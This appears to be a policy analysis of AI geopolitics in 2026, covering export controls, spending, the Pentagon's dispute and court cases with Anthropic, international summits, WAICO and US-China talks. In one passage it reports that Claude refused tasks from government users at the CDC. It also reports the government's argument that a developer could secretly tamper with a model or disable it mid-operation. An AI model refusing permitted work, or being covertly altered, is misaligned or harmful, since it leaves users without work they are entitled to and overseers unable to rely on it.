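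"Blocked" has since proved too strong. Three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where by Bessent's account they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two governments keep chips out of their talks on AI, which may have helped. But that principle required little of either side. An agreement to slow development would involve inspections, and China has little reason to open its data centres to a government it accuses of trying to hold back its industry. The controls could also help negotiators, because the United States could offer to relax them in return for concessions.

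Diplomacy has also affected the controls. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump was right, the wish for good relations weakened enforcement. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) nevertheless saw the new curbs as a test of the two countries' détente.

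### Public and private spending

Governments also compete by expanding their own supply of computing power. Most of the funding in the United States is private, while in China the state and its banks play a much larger part.

| Commitment | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| US: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, plans for 2026 | $650 billion | Private |
| US: Stargate data centres, announced January 2025, over four years | Up to $500 billion | Private |
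| US: CHIPS Act of 2022, incentives for chip factories | $39 billion | Public |
| China: third round of the chip investment fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Mostly public, including state banks |
| China: Bank of China's support for AI companies, announced January 2025, over five years | 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) | Loans and other finance from a state-owned bank |
| China: Alibaba, announced February 2025, over three years | A little over $53 billion | Private |
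| EU: InvestAI, launched February 2025 | €200 billion | €50 billion public, €150 billion in private pledges |

These figures give only a sense of scale, because they cover different periods, and companies and governments often spend less than they announce. The American and Chinese chip funds also pay for factories that make chips for cars and phones. InvestAI originally set aside €20 billion of public and private money for "gigafactories", which are large computing centres for training models.

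Each government has used its rivals to justify the spending. The Biden White House promised that the CHIPS Act would "counter China". Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China must become self-reliant in AI, including advanced chips. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI in Paris, she denied that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in the AI race.

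Rivalry between states explains public spending on computing power better than it explains private spending. The four American companies compete with one another and have customers to serve, so they would be building data centres even if China had no AI industry. OpenAI and its partners promised that Stargate would secure American leadership, but they announced it one day after DeepSeek released R1, too soon for a project of that size to have been a response to the model.

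### What governments spend on testing

Government testing bodies have far less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in the 2024 budget year. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, offered contracts worth about €9 million that year for outside help in assessing their most serious risks. China launched its counterpart in Paris in February 2025 as a network of existing organisations, and does not appear to have published a budget for it.

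The four American companies plan to spend more than $1.2 million a minute in 2026. At that rate they spend an amount equal to CAISI's $10 million in about eight minutes, and to the annual budget of Britain's AISI in a little over an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair because chips and buildings are expensive, while a simulated attack like those AISI runs can cost under $100. AISI can also use government supercomputers, and developers pay for their own safety work. But the testers need staff who could earn much more at the companies they examine, and a small budget limits how many models they can study when several come out in a month.

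Competition between states can also lead governments to fund safety testing. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government funded with £100 million in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted the country to become the home of global AI safety regulation. Britain could not outspend the United States or China on data centres, so it competed for influence by funding safety research.

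## The US government's disputes with Anthropic

Government testing institutes have small budgets, but governments also have security powers that can stop a developer's business at almost no cost to the government. In 2026 the Trump administration used such powers on American companies. It excluded Anthropic's models from military work and reportedly delayed the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

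### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms let the military use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks a target by itself. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of which is undisputed.

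That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Department of War told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

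On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

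Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

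### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence law passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
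| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish it for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it get fair notice? | No, it should have had notice beforehand | Yes, prompt notice afterwards was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael had made this argument in his memo, but the company cannot alter, shut down or see into a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that only Anthropic's public criticism set it apart. Michael had written in the memo that the risk had grown because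 the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The procedure was also poor. The department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters sent to congressional committees listed none. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order about contractors' other business with Anthropic.

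In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority started from the wording of the 2018 law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the system so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to grant. On that reading, a supply-chain risk doesn't require bad intentions. Anthropic trains limits into Claude that can stop the military from using it as it wants.

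The majority also relied on incidents in which Claude had refused tasks from government users, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Both look less serious in the California record. One set of refusals came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. The majority considered it enough that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

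Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. By CCIA's account, she read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. The law's wording partly supports each side. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest hidden hostility, as Henderson argued, but "any person" is plainly broader than the older law's "adversary."

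The different wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that the department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. The majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. Lin noted instead that nobody in the department had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

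Timing alone doesn't show whether the government punished Anthropic for refusing the term or for criticising it, because Anthropic did both in its statement of 26 February. Hegseth had already threatened the designation two days earlier, which supports the majority's view. But a disagreement over military contracts doesn't explain why Trump's order covered NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' civilian business. The Pentagon probably dropped Claude because Anthropic refused the term, and the wider punishment probably came from anger at the company.

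On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, so neither the department nor its contractors can use Claude for the department's work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

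### Whether China was a reason

Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentioned China. The reasons Lin quotes from Michael's memo are Anthropic's contract terms, its supposed demand to approve operations, its conduct in the press and its questions about one operation. The immediate military pressure came from the conflict with Iran. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the case, it cited "an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. American forces were using AI tools in the Iran conflict at the time, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

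Competition with China may still have shaped the department's demand. In his memo of 9 January, Hegseth described military AI as a race and made "any lawful use" a standard contract term. But the department had already demanded that term from Anthropic the previous autumn, so the memo cannot have started the dispute. The rule appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with realism, which suggests that ideology was a motive as well as speed. In their posts, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth attacked "Silicon Valley ideology".

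A government that cared only about beating China would have been reluctant to give up Claude, which Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities". Other agencies were keener to use Anthropic's technology. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency was deploying the company's newer model, Mythos, by about April.

Domestic competition made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Hegseth could point to other suppliers with no such limits, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the same time. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater". He had an interest in saying so, but some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If one American company can win a contract by accepting terms that another refuses, limits on military use can disappear even without competition from Chinese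 companies.

### The releases held up in June

In June 2026 the government reportedly kept Anthropic's strongest models off the market for about twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. It appears to have acted under the export controls that MacCarthy describes as an unofficial licensing system. Export controls can also delay a release inside the United States, because a company that sells access over the internet cannot easily keep out every foreign user.

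If MacCarthy is right about officials' motives, China mattered more here than in the Pentagon dispute. Fear of China would then have slowed American releases, though it is usually cited as a reason to speed them up. The delay was a substantial setback for an administration that wanted to stay ahead, since twenty days would have used up about a fifth of the lead that closed models had when Kimi K3 came out the following month. But a model that is good at hacking would also be useful to criminals with no connection to China, so the government could have had the same worry without a foreign competitor.

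A company has few ways to contest such a delay. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which Lin found the Pentagon's designation arbitrary. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but a twenty-day restriction would probably end before a court ruled.

### What security powers leave out

If officials learn that a new model can help someone shut down a power grid, they may not have time to persuade a judge before acting. The Pentagon case shows the risks of acting that quickly. Michael's memo was ready one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, so it could hardly have informed the decision. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin blocked the bans within three weeks of the lawsuit, but the two final rulings took about six months.

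Congress was supposed to act as a check in the meantime. It was what Bovens calls a forum, with a legal right to an explanation, but the letters it received omitted the required explanation, and it did not ask for more. The courts were a much better check because they could make the government produce its records and defend them. But the courts disagreed about how far to trust the department, and the D.C. Circuit insisted on "more deference" where national security is at stake.

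Anthropic, an American supplier with a Top Secret clearance, got less warning than the D.C. Circuit had required for a company accused of ties to China's military. That company, Hesai, is a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles, and it challenged its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. In August 2026 the court ruled that, without a particular need for urgency, the government should have notified Hesai and shown it the unclassified evidence before listing it, though Hesai stayed on the list. A month later the same court accepted that the government could notify Anthropic after acting. The two cases involved different laws, and the 2018 act used against Anthropic lets an agency delay notice when it finds an urgent security need.

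A designation can also do damage before any court examines it. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are Anthropic's own figures, given in a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut them. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The press and Congress would then know less about how the military wants to use AI. Suppliers can most easily avoid such disputes by setting no limits on how their AI is used.

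### Who decides the limits of military use

Trump's post said that military decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Much of this is hard to dispute, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and Amodei agreed that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant to make its limits more flexible, but an officer under attack would have good reason to think the proposal gave the company a veto.

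Anthropic argues that it knows how its models fail and should not have to sell them for work they cannot do safely. It also has reason to doubt that "lawful" is a sufficient limit. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The department can rewrite the directive, and its Barrier Removal Board can waive it. Trump and Xi's November understanding on human involvement is close to one of Anthropic's two limits, but a supplier could not enforce it in an American court.

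The two positions conflict less than the insults suggest. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. If several companies sell models of similar quality, the military loses some time and money when one refuses, but the refusal does not determine how it fights. A refusal comes closer to a veto if only one model is good enough, or if contractors have already built the model into their systems, as some had with Claude. In those cases the department has good reason to insist on its terms before it comes to depend on the model, but much less reason to punish a supplier that rejects them.

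Congress could settle the underlying question by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had forbidden, no matter which company supplied the AI. Neither Hegseth nor Amodei could change those limits alone.

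## International summits and rival organisations

A law from Congress could bind American suppliers, but not Chinese developers or the Russian army. Governments have looked for wider rules at a series of AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

### Four summits

| Summit | What governments agreed on safety | Who signed | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the risks together | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No country that attended |
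| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Countries should work out shared thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | AI should be safe and trustworthy, among other aims | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | The US and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust, through voluntary measures | 86 countries and two organisations, including the US and China | No major AI power |

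The Bletchley Declaration was the world's first international agreement on AI safety, according to Hajdari. It required no specific safeguards, but the governments involved commissioned a scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

The Seoul text was the most specific of the four. The ministers wanted proposals by the Paris summit for shared thresholds, meaning the capabilities at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds.

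In Paris, Vice President Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain refused to sign the summit statement for almost the opposite reason, saying it was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, but the British government denied this.

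The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi, although its chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration did not commit its signatories to anything.

Rivalry with China explains the summits' shift away from safety less well than the timing of Vance's speech suggests. Leaders at Seoul had already adopted innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety, and France chose its broader agenda in 2024, before Trump's election and before DeepSeek released R1. France also had an industry to promote, and President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. India wanted affordable access to AI and models that work in its own languages. As more countries joined, a smaller share of them had a frontier developer to regulate, and governments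 without one have more to gain from access to AI than from testing rules for developers in California.

### Whether companies kept their promises

On the second day at Bletchley, in a session without China, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other developers agreed that governments should be able to test their new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet let Britain's institute do so. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had tested only one new model each from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

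Sixteen companies made a more detailed promise in Seoul. They committed to assess risk continuously, set limits on acceptable risk and be more transparent, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below its own limit.

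Most of the American signatories published a framework in time, though xAI published only a draft, which it finished in August 2025. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu missed the deadline. Both are much smaller than Google or Microsoft, so cost may explain the delay better than nationality does. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety information. Google said it had honoured them.

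The promise to stop has weakened more than the promise to publish. The Seoul text makes no exception for careless rivals, yet OpenAI's framework now has a clause about competitors, and Anthropic no longer commits to the strictest safeguards unilaterally. Neither company has necessarily broken its promise, because the Seoul text let each company decide which risks were intolerable. A company can therefore decide that a risk is tolerable when a rival has already created it, which makes the promise nearly unenforceable.

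At the Paris summit, frontier developers made no new promises about catastrophic risk. In New Delhi, several agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published usage data, so the data-sharing commitment, at least, was easy to keep.

### The institutes and their names

The summits' most useful result may be the network of government institutes that test AI models. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. The institutes run joint exercises in which several of them test the same model to check whether they get the same results and whether its safeguards work equally well in different languages.

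The British and American institutes and the international network then dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The American institute changed its name in June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British change closely matched the Trump administration's complaints about censorship, so a wish to stay on good terms with Washington seems a likelier motive than fear of China. The institutes' work changed less than their names, and in July 2026 the British and American institutes were still testing Kimi K3 together.

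China is not a member of the network of AI safety institutes. Rivalry is an obvious reason, since the institutes handle unreleased American models and methods for getting dangerous answers out of them, and the United States is very unlikely to share either with China. But China also had no equivalent body when the network began. It launched one, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in Paris three months later. The network can still test Chinese models once their weights are public.

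### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed its own international AI body in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, it and 28 other states signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The United States, Britain and the EU did not join. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for China's state news agency that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

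Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyses the agreement article by article. Its four purposes are to make AI available to everyone, create a fair environment for its development, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with risks together. The agreement covers only civilian AI. The organisation is meant to train people, support open-source development, align its members' rules and technical standards, and match members that need AI with members that supply it. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves testing models, inspecting laboratories or penalising a member.

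A council of all members decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With the original 29 members, 14 votes could pass a decision at a meeting of 20. (Magliveras says 13, which is just under two-thirds.) The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so a few states could set the organisation's early direction. The organisation can also accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money does not distort its aims. It is unclear whether the council would refuse a large gift from a Chinese developer.

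Observers disagree about how WAICO relates to the United Nations. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. Under the agreement, WAICO should support the UN's work on AI, and any state may apply to join.

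The summits produced no common safety rule and WAICO has issued none so far, so WAICO has not split countries between two sets of rules. Countries can also belong to both camps. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO and of the testing network, and Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration.

A split could come over technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, puts harmonising them first among WAICO's functions. If its members accepted China's safety assessment as proof that a model is safe, they would be relying on a test that mostly covers what a chatbot may say. However, a WAICO rule requiring developers to test open-weight models for hacking skill before release would apply to some of the world's most important open models, and no Western forum can impose such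 a rule on Moonshot or DeepSeek. Magliveras takes the possibility of binding rules seriously, partly because the UN's discussions are unlikely to produce any. China has shown little sign of wanting such a rule, and its foreign ministry says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN has created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly Global Dialogue, both for civilian AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, and the Dialogue first met that July.

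A Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance met much more opposition in November. In committee, 79 countries voted for it, 57 voted against and 47 abstained. The United States and the EU both objected to the text (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said the aim was to stop AI from becoming a monopoly of a few states and companies (Алешин, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, 2026). European countries had mostly supported the scientific panel, so many of the 57 were probably objecting more to Russia, which was still at war with Ukraine, than to a role for the UN.

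### Military AI

Governments used to discuss military AI mainly as a question of autonomous weapons, but since 2023 they have paid more attention to its other uses, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The main forum for discussing those uses is a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. China declined to endorse a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

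In Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to accept them if an adversary does not. His description is unusually direct testimony that rivalry weakened a text, although it comes from a country that signed it.

States discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting safeguards from a draft agreement, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). They removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a person verify targets identified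 by AI before a strike. Such checks take time, and the Post also reported that American forces had used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran.

In November about 100 countries asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports a compromise that gives negotiators two years to develop rules but leaves open whether they will be binding. Guterres had urged the conference to move towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which the compromise does not guarantee. But because talks will continue, the headline of Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, slightly overstates the failure.

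The results look very different in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions call for progress towards rules but are not binding. Russia has consistently opposed them. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one, on which China abstained. China says it favours a ban, but only on weapons that meet a list of conditions, including that nobody can switch the weapon off once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

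Fear of an adversary is a plausible reason for all three positions, but the United States and Russia took the same side despite being rivals, and both were using AI in current wars. The Trump administration also opposes UN texts unrelated to AI. In October 2026 it cast the only vote against a resolution on illegal small arms, which 178 countries supported and which had passed without a vote in each of the previous four years, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

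### Whether competing forums raise standards

Rival forums could in principle be good for safety. Most countries have no frontier developer and can choose which group to join. If they want protection from dangerous AI, each side has a reason to offer stricter rules than the other to attract members. Being seen as the responsible power also brings influence.

There is some evidence for this. Seventeen Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments seven months after the Seoul summit, and China used the Paris summit to present its own safety association. But in both cases China was responding to forums it attended. Imitation explains these actions at least as well as competition does, and a complete split would make imitation harder.

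China and the United States have both offered other countries access to AI. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Hajdari reports that on the day of the WAICO signing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to promote American AI as the best available and to call attempts to build rivals to it a waste of money. Neither pitch included a stricter safety test. This could change after a serious accident in a country that had bought one side's models.

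The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy shows that trying to win other states' agreement can lower a standard. The treaty is legally binding, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024, according to DW's *US, UK, EU sign international AI treaty* (2024). To reach agreement, negotiators let each country decide how far to apply the treaty's rules to private companies. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* explains that this made the EU compromise on the approach of its AI Act, which covers both public and private bodies. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) also describes trade-offs made to reach consensus. Magliveras found in August 2026 that no state had ratified the treaty.

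Weapons treaties offer a more hopeful precedent. When the Geneva talks failed to ban landmines in the 1990s, a group of states negotiated a ban elsewhere, and most countries joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same if the next two years produce no treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

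## Talks between the United States and China

Nearly all frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between the two governments alone would cover most frontier development. They have held official talks on AI since 2024. So far they have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions.

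### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, between American security and foreign policy officials and a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry. There was no second round under President Biden. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, and it is still their clearest agreement on AI. It required little concession from either side, since neither had proposed to let a machine make that decision.

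During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China adopted a new description of their relationship, "strategic stability", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit bases on "fairness and reciprocity". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, found that the two sides meant different things by the term, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. By September, Xi was describing a relationship in which competition stays "within proper limits", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China can use that phrase to argue against American export controls. On AI, the visit mainly prepared the way for talks. Reuters reported in July that the two governments were planning them, according to Asia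 Times (2026).

Those talks began in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of an account of trade negotiations. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). These negotiators outrank the officials who went to Geneva and have better access to their presidents. But AI is now on the same agenda as coal, tariffs and rare earths, and either side could hold up a safety measure to win a concession on another issue.

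| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Officials raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Officials objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | "Strategic stability", with a list of trade deals | "Strategic stability" as a guide to the whole relationship |
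| Washington, 24 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting next by November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI, and human involvement in military decisions | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

The two accounts of the Washington summit agree on substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced an agreement to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the same outcomes, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference may be only stylistic, but it could matter in a written agreement, because a rule about AI would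 cover a shopping website, while a rule about superintelligence might not cover any system that exists today.

The accounts differ much more after Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported the agreement on military decisions the next day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and its sentence on AI reports what Xi said the two countries should do.

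It is unclear whether the round of talks due by November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the round. Brookings, a Washington think tank, scheduled a public discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) for 23 November. By early December neither government appeared to have published a date, participant list or result for a separate meeting of specialists.

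Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out in January. Neither side has announced an AI agreement for them to sign. They could use the meeting to settle how the incident channel will work, but the January deadline makes trade more urgent.

### What would trigger a warning

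In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Such a channel therefore depends on each country admitting its own incidents.

Almost all other details of the channel are undefined. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would have to tell the other. A week after Bessent's speech, there had been no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

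The most detailed list of what is missing comes from *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account wants the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had very little time in September and left these specifics for November.

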